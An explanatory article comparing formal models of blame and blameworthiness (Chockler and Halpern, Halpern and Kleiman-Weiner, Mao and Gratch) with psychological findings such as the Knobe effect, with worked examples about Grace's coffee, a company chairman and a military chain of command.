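Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is therefore closer to what Cushman's participants called wrongness than to what they called blame. It depends on what the agent expected, not on the actual result. To predict how much people would blame Peter and Hal, an observer would need to combine degree of blame with responsibility, but the definitions don't specify how.

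Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their definitions. They give the example of President Truman's decision to drop the atomic bombs. They say he was certainly responsible in part for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that a moral judgment also has to consider what else he could have done. Mao and Gratch object that a definition of blame with no place for intention or freedom of choice is inconsistent with psychological theories. These omissions can matter a great deal. In a case described by Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), police marksmen were causally responsible for a barrister's death but not legally responsible, because they had acted in reasonable defence of themselves or others.

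### What else Grace could have done

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness does consider alternatives. For each one, the observer works out how much it would have lowered the probability of harm, then makes an allowance for any extra cost to the agent. If *a* is what the agent did and *a*′ is an alternative, the formula is

$$B(a, a') = \max\big(0,\ P(\text{harm} \mid a) - P(\text{harm} \mid a')\big) \times \frac{N - \max\big(0,\ c(a') - c(a)\big)}{N}$$

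Here *c* is the cost of an action and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any alternative. The larger *N* is, the less the agent can excuse itself by pointing to the cost. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of *B* for any alternative. (The paper's explanation of the formula swaps the two costs at one point, which would excuse agents for avoiding cheap precautions instead of expensive ones.)

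Suppose Grace thinks there is a 10% chance that the powder is poison and uses it anyway, at no cost to herself. With *N* = 10, her alternatives might look like this:

| Alternative | Chance of poisoning her friend | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serve the coffee black | 0 | 2 | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.080 |
| Ask a technician, who is occasionally wrong | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.09 × 0.95 = 0.086 |
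| Drive to a shop for sugar | 0 | 6 | 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040 |

Her degree of blameworthiness is 0.086, for not asking the technician. Asking isn't the safest option, but it would have removed most of the risk for very little trouble. If *N* were 100, the extra trouble would hardly matter, and the highest figure would be 0.098, for not serving the coffee black.

The allowance for cost is meant for cases like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of Bob, who could save Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing and Tom dies. His choice raises the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we don't usually blame people for refusing to sacrifice their lives. If dying has a cost of 95 and *N* is 100, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is only 0.05.

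An agent is also blameworthy only for harm it could have made less likely. In another example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would give the sixth person an 80% chance of survival but wouldn't help the other five. If we ignore costs, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the rest.

Grace's 0.086 seems low for someone who takes a one-in-ten chance of killing her friend, but the formula measures how much she raised the probability of the harm, not how bad the harm is. If the worst she risked was putting salt in the coffee, the same costs and probabilities would give the same 0.086. The numbers are therefore useful mainly for comparing people's possible actions when the harm at stake is the same.

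A high degree of blameworthiness doesn't mean that the agent did wrong, either. The bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy for the death of the man on the side track, since he would have lived if she had done nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness, causation and intention as separate ingredients of a moral judgment.

The two definitions give the same value for each of the ten marksmen. If one of them had refused to fire, the probability of the prisoner's death would have fallen from 1 to 0.9, so his blameworthiness is 0.1. In the election, however, a voter who is sure that the other ten will vote for the candidate can't affect the result, so her blameworthiness is 0, while her degree of blame by Chockler and Halpern's definition is 1/6.

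This is a serious gap when many people cause a harm together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each justifiably believes that the others will overfish anyway, each has a very low degree of blameworthiness. But as a group they could easily have prevented the collapse, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's definitions could help divide the group's blameworthiness among its members, but leave the details to further research.

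### Being at fault for not knowing

Grace may have put poison in her friend's coffee without any suspicion that it was poison. That settles what she knew, but not whether she should have known. The Model Penal Code, a model for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes four levels of fault. Applied to Grace, they are:

| Level | Grace's state of mind |
|---|---|
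| Purpose | She uses the powder in order to poison her friend |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain that it will poison him, but that isn't why she uses it |
| Recklessness | She knows there is a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and ignores it |
| Negligence | She isn't aware of such a risk, but she should be |

The second level resembles oblique intent. Neither formula can distinguish it from the first level, because neither includes what Grace wants. Cushman's participants did care about what an agent wanted, especially when deciding on punishment.

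Recklessness and negligence differ in whose probabilities we use to assign blame. A reckless Grace is to blame by her own estimate of the risk, but a negligent Grace gives the risk a probability of zero. To find her at fault, the observer has to replace her beliefs with the ones she ought to have had.

Both pairs of researchers allow for this. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he believed when he gave the drug. But if the danger is well documented, a lawyer could argue that he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is quite high given the beliefs he would have had if he had done so. Chockler and Halpern add that the doctor's beliefs after the death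 would also give a higher degree of blame, because he would now think it more likely that the drug was the cause. Different legal theories have used each of these three sets of beliefs.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also reject the agent's own estimate in some cases. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, but that belief shouldn't excuse him. Their formula works with whatever probabilities the observer considers appropriate, which makes it flexible but leaves observers to decide what the agent should have known, often the point they disagree about most.

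Another approach is to judge an earlier decision of the agent's by the beliefs he held at the time. Suppose a doctor doesn't read the leaflet that comes with a drug, though he knows one leaflet in a thousand contains a warning that would save a patient's life. By his own estimate, reading it would lower the risk of a death by 0.001, so his blameworthiness for skipping it is at most 0.001. Now suppose this leaflet does contain a warning, the drug has a 50% chance of killing the patient, and a safe alternative is available. By the probabilities he would have had after reading the leaflet, his blameworthiness for prescribing the drug is about 0.5.

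The two figures for the same lazy doctor differ by a factor of 500. Under the first, the death was mostly bad luck, since he could have skipped hundreds of leaflets without hurting anyone. Under the second, he is judged as if he knew what the leaflet would have told him. Someone who thinks Hal and Peter deserve the same punishment will probably prefer the first. Either way, the effort needed to find out should matter. It is reasonable to expect a doctor to spend five minutes reading a leaflet, but not to read everything ever published about the drug.

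Wilful ignorance means avoiding information so as not to know. Suppose Grace sees part of a warning label on the jar and turns the jar to the wall without reading the rest. Under the Model Penal Code, someone counts as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes that it isn't. So if Grace thinks the powder is probably poison, she can't defend herself by saying that she didn't read the whole label.

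The formulas account for part of this. If Grace gives poison a probability of 0.6, her degree of blame is 0.6 by her own beliefs, and her blameworthiness is nearly as high because she could have read the label with almost no effort. But another visitor with the same suspicion and an unlabelled jar would be about as blameworthy if she could easily have served the coffee black. Grace seems worse because she turned the jar round. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention can capture this difference. Grace intended to stay ignorant if she would have left the jar alone had she been sure of staying ignorant anyway.

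### Carelessness, foresight and causation

Carelessness can be hard to separate from bad luck in experiments as well. Nobes and colleagues (2023) gave 300 people stories about someone who unintentionally kills a suspected intruder with either a bat or a gun. The victim turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. The choice of weapon affects how negligent the agent was, and the victim's identity is a matter of luck. Cushman's stories don't vary negligence in this way. Some of his participants may have blamed Jenny for an accident because they thought she should have realised that metal conducts heat.

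In *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, Mandel (2010) asked people what had caused a harm, who had control over the situation and how foreseeable the harm was. How much they blamed each person depended on how much they thought that person had caused the harm, and their ratings of control and foreseeability didn't predict blame. People also blamed an innocent person less when they thought the negligent one had contributed more to the harm, but they didn't excuse the negligent person because of what the innocent one had done.

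Foreseeability may still matter, because it may affect what people count as a cause. In *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015) report that people blame someone more if they think he caused a harm, and are also more willing to say he caused it if they already blame him. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate the events in sequences that ended badly, and found that intentional actions got higher ratings for both causation and blame. Someone who says that Grace "caused" her friend's death may therefore already be taking a view about what she knew.

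## The chairman and the environment: side effects judged intentional

People's views about blame may also affect what they think an agent did intentionally. Knobe (2003) tested this in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* with a story about a company chairman. The vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. In a second version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

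Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of the two versions. Most said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but few said that he helped it intentionally. Another 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill and says he cares only about taking the hill. In one version he knows that this will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and in the other he knows that it will move them out of it. The results were similar, and psychologists now call this difference between harming and helping the Knobe effect.

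Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of people in Germany and found an even larger difference:

| Experiment | Participants | Harm called intentional | Help called intentional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knobe, chairman | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Knobe, lieutenant | 42 | 77% | 30% |
| Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, chairman | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% |

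FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists two more successful replications of Knobe's study, both from 2018. The German sample removes the worry that people in parks and psychology classes are unusual, but it can't show that the effect is equally strong in other countries.

### Why the answers should match

If an observer first works out what an agent intended and then decides on blame or praise, the moral value of the effect should matter only at the second step. The chairman's state of mind seems to be the same in both versions, since he knows about the effect, doesn't care about it and wants the profit. Such an observer should therefore give the same answer about intention both times.

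The formal definitions treat the harm and the help alike. The chairman intends neither effect under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because he would start the programme for the profit either way. He obliquely intends both under Ashton's, because he is practically certain of them. Most of Knobe's participants judged the harm intentional and the help unintentional, so they disagreed with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition about the harm and with Ashton's about the help.

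Before the chairman experiment, philosophers disagreed about whether it is ever right to say that an agent brought about a side effect intentionally. Alfred Mele had argued that it never is, while Michael Bratman thought it sometimes is. Knobe and Bertram Malle had concluded in earlier work that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. After the experiment, Knobe called that conclusion too hasty. Mele also withdrew his view after reading an early version of Knobe's paper.

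### A concept that depends on norms

Knobe's explanation is that the ordinary concept of intentional action is itself sensitive to whether an effect is good or bad. In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Machery (2008) sets out one version of this as a procedure in which people ask whether the agent foresaw the effect if it is bad, and whether it was only a side effect if it is good. They therefore judge the chairman's harm to the environment intentional because he foresaw it, but not his help, because it was only a side effect.

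Knobe's participants gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but 1.4 for praise. Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. This is consistent with the view that people use the concept of intentional action to assign blame and praise, but it is also consistent with several of the other explanations.

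The simple procedure fails on Phelan and Sarkissian's story about a city planner. He adopts a plan to clean up pollution, knowing that it will increase joblessness, and says he feels awful about it. People rated the joblessness as bad but didn't say that he caused it intentionally.

A later version of Knobe's explanation handles this case better. He told Yale Scientific that people compare the same attitude with different expectations. Suppose we rate attitudes from −5 for strongly against to 5 for strongly in favour, and expect a decent person to be at −3 on harming the environment and 3 on helping it. The chairman is at 0 on both, so he is much more willing to do harm than we expect and much less willing to help. The city planner is against joblessness, as we expect him to be, so we don't call the joblessness intentional.

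Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) tested this idea and found that shifts in the expected attitude accounted for people's judgments of intention better than the other explanations they examined. When they changed the expected attitude experimentally, the judgments changed as predicted.

### The wish to blame

The psychologist Mark Alicke and the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer think people are making a mistake about the chairman. Nadelhoffer argues that the harm provokes an emotional reaction that biases an otherwise rational judgment, and that without that reaction, people would say the chairman neither harmed nor helped the environment intentionally. Alicke's work suggests that blame influences judgments of causation in a similar way. Alicke and colleagues also describe the "intuitive prosecutor", who would rather blame a wrongdoer too much than too little. The psychologist Cory Clark argues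 that the wish to praise someone can likewise make an action seem more intentional.

The German results give this explanation mixed support. First-generation immigrants were about 10 percentage points less likely than Germans without a migration background to call the harm intentional, and they also blamed the chairman less. But managers were about 5 points more likely than non-managers to call it intentional, yet blamed him no more than non-managers did. If a wish to blame him explained their answers, they should have blamed him more. These comparisons were exploratory, and Schmidt-Petri and colleagues say their data can't settle why individuals answer as they do.

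A bigger problem is that people also call side effects intentional when there is hardly anything to blame anyone for. Knobe and Mendlow wrote a story about Susan, the president of a computer company, who approves a programme that will increase sales in Massachusetts and reduce them by a slightly smaller amount in New Jersey. Of the people who read it, 75% said she reduced sales in New Jersey intentionally. When Phelan and Sarkissian used similar stories, most people called the side effects intentional but neither bad nor blameworthy. The wish to blame may still strengthen the effect in the chairman's case, but it can't be the whole explanation.

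### A cost accepted for a benefit

Machery offers a non-moral explanation. He proposes that people see the harm to the environment as a drawback that the chairman accepts in return for profit, and that they consider such drawbacks intentional. Helping the environment isn't a drawback, so people don't consider it intentional.

To test this, Machery gave 126 students a story about Joe, who is thirsty and wants the biggest smoothie in the shop. In one version, the cashier tells him that the smoothie now costs a dollar more. In the other, it comes in a free commemorative cup. Joe doesn't care about the dollar or the cup. Of the students who read about the dollar, 95% said that he paid it intentionally, but only 45% of those who read about the cup said that he got it intentionally. Most students rated both actions as neutral rather than blameworthy or praiseworthy.

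One objection is that paying is a means of getting the smoothie, while the cup is a side effect, and people may have called the payment intentional for that reason. Machery considers it simpler to explain Joe's and the chairman's cases the same way, but Susan's case is better evidence for his view because the lost sales in New Jersey don't help her sell anything in Massachusetts.

The city planner is a problem for this explanation too. He accepts joblessness as a cost of cleaner air, so if the explanation were right, people would have said that he caused it intentionally. Another problem is Ron Mallon's example of a terrorist who attacks Americans and, as a side effect, either harms Australians or helps orphans. He welcomes both effects, so neither is a cost to him, but people called only the harm intentional. Machery leaves open whether the agent has to see the effect as a cost or whether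 it is enough that the reader does. If the reader's view is enough, the terrorist case fits Machery's explanation, but the planner case still doesn't.

### Keeping intention before blame

In Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe's *A Theory of Blame* (2014), the observer decides about intention before blame. Their path model has these steps:

1. The observer notices that something has broken a norm.
2. The observer decides whether an agent caused it. If nobody did, there is nobody to blame.
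3. The observer decides whether the agent brought it about intentionally.
4. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons, and blames the agent less if they justify what happened.
5. If not, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented it and whether the agent could have.

The chairman can get a lot of blame without having harmed the environment intentionally, because the vice-president warned him and he could have refused. This fits the German study, in which the 110 people who said he didn't harm the environment intentionally still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7, on a scale from 1 (no blame) to 6 (the most severe).

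Malle and colleagues attribute the much larger number who said that he did partly to the question. If people can answer only yes or no, saying no may sound like excusing the chairman. Adams and Steadman had made a similar suggestion. Sytsma, Schwenkler and Bishop point out that if this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when people have another way to hold him responsible.

Guglielmo and Malle asked people whether it was most accurate to say that the chairman harmed the environment willingly, knowingly, intentionally or purposefully. 86% chose "knowingly", and only 1% chose "intentionally".

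This shows that "intentionally" isn't the word most people would choose for what he did, but not that they think it is false. If you ask people whether a square is best described as a square or a rectangle, most will choose "square", although it is also a rectangle. It would be more informative to ask people to judge each of the four descriptions separately, after telling them that more than one can be true.

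Guglielmo and Malle also question whether people see the chairman's state of mind as the same in both versions. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010), they report six studies of whether blame distorts judgments of intention. Malle and colleagues say that when researchers measured what people inferred about an agent's desires or the difficulty of the action, the difference between good and bad effects shrank or disappeared. They also object that nobody has measured the early moral judgment that, in Knobe's account, influences judgments of intention.

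In the path model, the observer first notices that a norm has been violated. The violation can therefore influence the judgment of intention, provided that the observer hasn't already decided how much to blame the agent.

### A broken norm as evidence

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, explain why a broken norm might reasonably have this influence. If a speaker wears an academic gown at a graduation ceremony, we learn little about her because everyone expects her to wear one. If she wears it to a café, she must have some reason that outweighs the usual reasons not to. Similarly, a chairman who harms the environment must have a reason that outweighs the norm against doing so.

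The first experiment changed only the norm and kept the side effect the same. In one story, a programme had a 25% chance of harming the environment. The industry standard allowed a risk of up to 5% in one version and up to 45% in the other, so the same decision broke the standard in the first version and met it in the second. In another story, the norm was only a convention about a product's colour. Across all the stories, 300 students rated a side effect as more intentional when it broke the norm.

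But the difference was small. When Uttich and Lombrozo repeated the 25% story with 431 people, the average ratings were 4.96 out of 7 for breaking the standard and 4.42 for meeting it. On the same scale, a different group rated the harm in Knobe's original story at 5.3 and the help at 1.4. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that people disapproved of harming the environment even when the industry allowed it, which would have kept both ratings high in the 25% story.

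Their second experiment reversed the norms. Bob works for a supervillain who wants his henchmen to do as much evil as possible. He robs a bank using a nerve toxin, which he knows will also harm the townspeople's health in one version of the story and improve it in another. He doesn't care about this effect in either version. In a matching story, he works for a superhero and uses the toxin to stop a robbery. When Bob worked for the superhero, people rated the harm as more intentional than the help. When he worked for the supervillain, they rated the help as slightly more intentional, although they still thought helping was good and harming was bad.

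This is hard to explain if people simply call bad effects intentional. But only 96 students took part, with eight reading each version of each story. They had to answer as if they were the hero's or villain's assistant, so some may have been guessing what the villain would want to hear.

### What the choice reveals about the chairman's values

A small calculation shows why accepting a known harm can be better evidence. Suppose the profit is worth 10 to the chairman and rejecting the programme is worth 0. Let *v* be how much he values the environment, so that he loses *v* if the programme harms it and gains *v* if the programme helps it:

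$$EU(\text{harmful programme}) = 10 - v \qquad EU(\text{helpful programme}) = 10 + v$$

If he always chooses the better option, he will approve the harmful programme only if *v* is at most 10. He will approve the helpful one unless *v* is below −10, which would mean that he dislikes the environment more than he likes the profit. We therefore learn an upper limit on how much he cares if he approves the harmful programme, but very little if he approves the helpful one, because few people dislike the environment that much.

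Now suppose an observer considers four kinds of chairman equally likely. Using the noisy-rational rule with β = 1, their probabilities after he approves the programme are:

| Chairman's attitude to the environment | *v* | After he accepts the harm | After he accepts the help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wants to harm it | −5 | 33% | 25% |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 33% | 25% |
| Cares a little | 5 | 33% | 25% |
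| Cares a lot | 20 | 0% | 25% |

The observer also hears the chairman say that he doesn't care about the environment. If a chairman who doesn't care would say so with probability 0.8, and each other type of chairman with probability 0.2, the probability that he really doesn't care rises to 67% in the harm version and 57% in the help version, so the observer learns more about him from the harm.

But this difference depends on the observer doubting the chairman's word. An observer who believed him completely would be certain of his indifference in both versions and would learn nothing more about his attitude from the harm.

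### Indifference or intention?

Even in the harm version, the probability that the chairman wants to harm the environment is only 17%. That is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that a quarter of all chairmen want to. Of the four types of chairman, only the one who wants to harm the environment would intend the harm by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. The calculation can therefore explain why people think the chairman doesn't care much about the environment, but not why 82% or 90.5% of them say he harmed it intentionally.

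Uttich and Lombrozo suggest two ways to close this gap. If the chairman values the environment less than profit, that may be enough to meet people's requirements for desire and intention, even if he has no active wish to harm it. Or people may call an action intentional when the agent had a clear alternative and rejected it. Both suggestions make it easier for a harm to count as intentional, which brings them close to Knobe's view. The remaining disagreement is whether the norm is only evidence of what the agent values or part of what "intentionally" means.

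Their third experiment doesn't settle this. They asked 156 students to predict what the chairman and a doctor in a similar story would do next. Some students knew nothing about the two men's past behaviour. Predictions from students who had read about a harmful side effect differed more from this group's than predictions from those who had read about a helpful one. This is good evidence that people learn more from a broken norm, but an indifferent chairman is also likely to do more harm if that is profitable.

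A better test would include, in both versions, the same convincing evidence of exactly how much the chairman values the environment, such as a record of what he has given up to protect it. If people still called only the harm intentional, they couldn't be inferring a difference in his values. Even then, Machery doubts that an experiment could show whether norms belong to the concept of intentional action or only affect how people use it, because philosophers have no agreed theory of what belongs to a concept.

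The choice of words matters more than the theory for an observer who relies on other people's reports. If the farmer's neighbours say that he killed the barn owls intentionally, they may mean only that he knew about the danger and laid the poison anyway. The observer should ask them what the farmer knew and whether he wanted the owls dead.

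## The sergeant and the lieutenant: blame in a chain of command

The chairman ordered the harmful programme, and the vice-president carried it out. Knobe asked people only about the chairman, but an observer assigning blame has to consider both. Mao and Gratch designed their 2012 model for cases like this, in which one person decides, another acts, and they talk about it first.

They tested it in the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, the training system behind the earlier example of the troop and its squads. A student plays a lieutenant whose troop is on its way to reinforce another unit when one of its vehicles seriously injures a boy. Computer programs play the other characters. In one run, the student ordered his sergeant to send two of the troop's four squads ahead. The sergeant called this a bad idea because it would split the troop, and suggested sending one squad to scout the route instead.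 The student repeated the order. The sergeant said he was obeying against his own recommendation, then ordered a squad leader called Lopez to move, and Lopez did.

*The Social Credit Assignment Problem (Extended Version)* (Mao and Gratch, 2003) adds that the student then had too few resources left to help the boy promptly. An observer who blamed whoever directly caused the split would blame Lopez. Most people would look further up the chain of command, and the model is meant to do the same.

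### Attribution theory

Attribution theory is the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour and events. It goes back to Fritz Heider's work in the 1950s. Mao and Gratch rely on two later versions, by Kelly Shaver and Bernard Weiner.

In Shaver's version, someone who learns of a bad outcome asks whether a person caused it or it was an accident of nature, whether that person foresaw and intended it, and whether he acted voluntarily or was coerced. Each answer can raise or lower his responsibility. *Using Qualitative Reasoning for the Attribution of Moral Responsibility* (Tomai and Forbus, 2008) also includes Shaver's question of whether the person could understand that the outcome was wrong. Someone who couldn't may bear some responsibility but no blame.

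A responsible person can still escape blame with an excuse or a justification. To make an excuse, the person disputes one of the earlier answers, as in "I didn't know" or "he made me do it". To offer a justification, they accept responsibility but give a good reason for the act, such as self-defence.

Weiner puts more weight on control, arguing that people can be responsible for things they didn't intend but not for things they couldn't control. He also considers outcome intention more important than act intention for judging responsibility. The lieutenant clearly meant to send two squads, but that doesn't settle whether he meant to split his troop.

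Mao and Gratch use Shaver's questions without requiring the observer to ask them in a fixed order, and they leave out excuses and justifications. In their model, causation and coercion determine who is responsible, and intention determines how responsible they are. They want to describe how people judge one another in everyday life, not how people or courts ought to judge.

### What the conversation shows

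The observer in the training exercise is the program playing the sergeant. It can't see into the student's mind, so it draws conclusions from what people say:

| Evidence | What the observer infers |
|---|---|
| Someone passes on information | Speaker and hearer both know it |
| Someone makes a request | The speaker wants it done |
| Someone gives an order | The speaker intends it, and the hearer has an obligation to do it |
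| Someone rejects an order | The hearer doesn't intend it |
| Someone agrees without any obligation | The hearer intends it |
| Someone obeys after showing unwillingness | Strong evidence of coercion |
| Someone obeys without having shown any view | Weaker evidence of coercion |

Each inference holds only as long as nothing contradicts it. After the sergeant's warning, the observer infers that the lieutenant knows that sending two squads would split the troop and that he could send one instead. The repeated order is therefore much more informative than the original, which he might have given without thinking of the danger or the alternative. The sergeant's objection also shows that he didn't want to send two squads, so his obedience is strong evidence of coercion.

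Lopez only says "Yes, sir", and the observer infers that the sergeant coerced him too. Those two words are weak evidence of coercion, because Lopez may have been eager to go, and soldiers who agree with an order don't usually say so. Under this rule, almost every order that a subordinate obeys without comment counts as coercion.

### What the plan shows

Coercing someone to act isn't always the same as coercing them to cause a particular outcome. To tell the difference, the observer uses a plan library that also lists who performs each action and who has authority over it.

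A person coerced into an action is also coerced into the effects shared by every way of doing it, because they cannot avoid them. If there is only one way, that includes all the action's effects. The lieutenant ordered the sergeant to send two squads, so the sergeant could not obey without splitting the troop. If the lieutenant had let him choose how to support the other unit, the sergeant could have sent one squad. The lieutenant would then have coerced him to support the unit but not to split the troop, and the sergeant would be responsible for the split if he chose to send two.

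Someone can also coerce a person indirectly by removing the alternatives. Suppose a supply officer had taken away the equipment needed to send one scouting squad, so that the sergeant could only send two. Under Mao and Gratch's rules, the officer would share responsibility for coercing the sergeant. They hadn't yet programmed the rules for indirect coercion when they ran their experiments.

The plan also provides evidence of foreknowledge. The observer assumes that the people who perform or authorise an action know its usual effects, unless it has reason to think otherwise. It therefore assumes Lopez knew that moving two squads would split the troop, even though nobody told him.

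A coerced person still intends to act. In Mao and Gratch's example, someone threatened with death hands over a wallet intentionally, to stay alive. The observer therefore can't treat evidence that the sergeant meant to obey as evidence that he acted freely.

### Working up the chain

The algorithm for assigning responsibility starts with the outcome and works upwards:

1. Find the action that directly caused the outcome, and hold the person who performed it responsible.
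2. If the person with authority over that action coerced the performer to cause the outcome, hold the authority responsible instead.
3. Move up to the larger action that this one belonged to and repeat the check. Stop when there is no coercion or no higher action.
4. Give the responsible person a high degree of responsibility if he intended the outcome, a low degree if he didn't, and a medium degree if the evidence doesn't show which.

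Blame is the degree of responsibility multiplied by how bad the outcome was. People who made the action possible share the responsibility. Someone who tries to cause harm and fails can get as much blame as someone who succeeds.

The algorithm starts with Lopez because he moved the squads. The sergeant coerced him into splitting the troop, so responsibility passes to the sergeant, and then to the lieutenant, who coerced the sergeant. The algorithm stops there because there is no evidence that anyone coerced the lieutenant and the action is at the top of the plan. It assigns the lieutenant a high degree of responsibility because the observer has inferred that he intended to split the troop.

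### Did the lieutenant intend to split the troop?

Mao and Gratch draw that inference by comparing the two options. Suppose someone freely chooses A over B, and A has all of B's effects plus some others. Under their rule, he must intend at least one of the additional effects, since otherwise he would have had no reason to prefer A. Both options support the other unit, but only sending two squads splits the troop, so Mao and Gratch conclude that the lieutenant intended the split.

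The paper's own diagram of the plan contradicts this, because it also includes the effects "Not Fractured" and "Route Secured". The troop stays together only if the lieutenant sends one squad. Securing the route is presumably also an effect of sending one squad, since that squad would go ahead to scout. Sending one squad therefore has at least one effect that sending two doesn't, so the rule's condition isn't met.

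The observer can still use Mao and Gratch's more general principle, which covers cases where each option has effects the other lacks. Someone who chooses A over B either intends an effect that only A has or doesn't intend an effect that only B has, or both. The lieutenant may have intended to split the troop, but indifference to keeping it together would be enough to explain his choice.

The rule's condition does hold in the 2003 version, where Mao and Gratch compare only effects with a positive or negative utility. They count support for the other unit as good and splitting the troop as bad, and leave out the rest. But the conclusion then depends on which effects the observer counts. It is odd to count splitting the troop as a harm while giving no value to keeping it together.

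Both versions leave out the most obvious reason for sending two squads, which is that two can presumably give more help than one. The plan records only whether the other unit gets support, not how much. Suppose the lieutenant values two squads' support at 10 and one squad's at 6, and splitting the troop subtracts 3. Sending two squads is then worth 7 and sending one is worth 6. If the troop were going to split anyway, sending one would be worth only 3, so he would still send two. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, he therefore doesn't intend the split. If the other unit were going to get two squads' worth of support anyway, sending one would be better, so he does intend the extra support.

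Another of Mao and Gratch's rules leads to the same conclusion. Someone who follows a plan intends its goal and the steps that lead to it, but not its side effects. They describe supporting the other unit as the team's goal, and splitting the troop does nothing to achieve it. Under this rule, the lieutenant's degree of responsibility falls from high to low. An observer who found the evidence unclear would rate it medium.

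The program uses the expected-utility recogniser only when conversation and the comparison of options leave the intention unclear, so it never had to choose between the rules. If it had checked the comparison's condition properly, it would have needed the recogniser to identify the lieutenant's plan.

We can still blame him severely, because he knew what would happen, had an alternative and insisted. But the model can assign him a high degree of responsibility only by classifying the split as intended.

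### Testing the rules on people

Mao and Gratch tested most of their rules on people, though not the comparison of options. They wrote four versions of the chairman story and gave them to 48 computer science graduate students and staff at the University of Southern California. The 30 readers of each version answered yes-or-no questions about what the characters knew, wanted and intended and whether anyone was coerced. They then rated how much each character was to blame for the harm, from 1 for a little to 6 for a lot.

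| Story | Blame for chairman | Blame for vice-president | Model's answer |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Vice-president wrongly says the programme is harmless, and chairman approves it | 3.00 | 3.73 | Vice-president, low |
| Vice-president warns of the harm, and chairman orders the programme | 5.63 | 3.77 | Chairman, low |
| Same, but vice-president first suggests a harmless, less profitable programme | 5.63 | 3.23 | Chairman, low |
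| Chairman lets vice-president choose a simple, harmful way or a complex, harmless one, and vice-president chooses the simple way | 4.13 | 5.20 | Vice-president, high |

The model gave the majority's answer to all 17 yes-or-no questions, and 446 of the 510 individual answers, or 87%, agreed with it. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

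$$\kappa = \frac{P(\text{agreement}) - P(\text{agreement by chance})}{1 - P(\text{agreement by chance})}$$

For example, if two people agree 87% of the time and would agree half the time by chance, kappa is 0.37 / 0.5 = 0.74. Mao and Gratch calculated kappa between the model and each participant and got an average of 0.732, which counts as substantial agreement on the scale they used.

They also asked participants to circle the lines of the story that led to each answer, and compared these with the lines the model's rules used. The average accuracy was 0.85. This figure makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because lines that both the rule and the participant ignored count as matches. Suppose a story has six lines, a rule uses one of them and a participant circles a different one. They have no evidence in common, but the accuracy is 0.67 because both ignored the other four lines.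 The rule about side effects had the lowest accuracy, at 0.70.

That rule also produced one of the clearest disagreements between the model and the readers. When the chairman ordered the programme after the warning, the model's answer was that he didn't intend to harm the environment, but 10 of the 30 readers thought he did. That is still far fewer than the 82% who told Knobe that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The question here was whether the harm was his "intention", which may suggest a purpose more strongly than "intentionally" does. Readers could also say beforehand that he knew about the harm, and this chairman never said he didn't care about it. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

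People mostly accepted the rules about coercion. When the vice-president simply agreed to the order, 22 of 30 thought the chairman had coerced her to start the programme. When she suggested an alternative first, 29 of 30 thought so. But only 21 of those 30 thought he had also coerced her to harm the environment, although this follows automatically in the model. The others may have thought she could have refused.

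### The wrong person's blame is low

In all four stories, the model picked the character whom people blamed more, but its degrees of responsibility matched people's ratings poorly. People gave their highest rating, 5.63, to the chairman who ordered the programme despite the warning, while the model gave him its lowest degree. It gave the same degree to the vice-president who honestly thought the programme was harmless, and people rated him at 3.73.

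This happens because the algorithm ignores foreknowledge when it sets the degree. Someone who knowingly accepts a harm and someone who doesn't foresee it both lack the intention to cause it, so both get "low". In the 2003 version, Mao and Gratch reserved the low degree for people who didn't foresee the outcome, which would have avoided this mistake.

The high degree for the vice-president in the last story also looks suspect. The algorithm assigns it only to someone who intended the outcome, and the model presumably inferred her intention by comparing the options, as it did with the lieutenant. Both ways of running the programme raise profits equally, and only the simple way harms the environment. But she may have chosen that way because it was simple, and the list of effects leaves out simplicity, just as it left out the extra support from a second squad.

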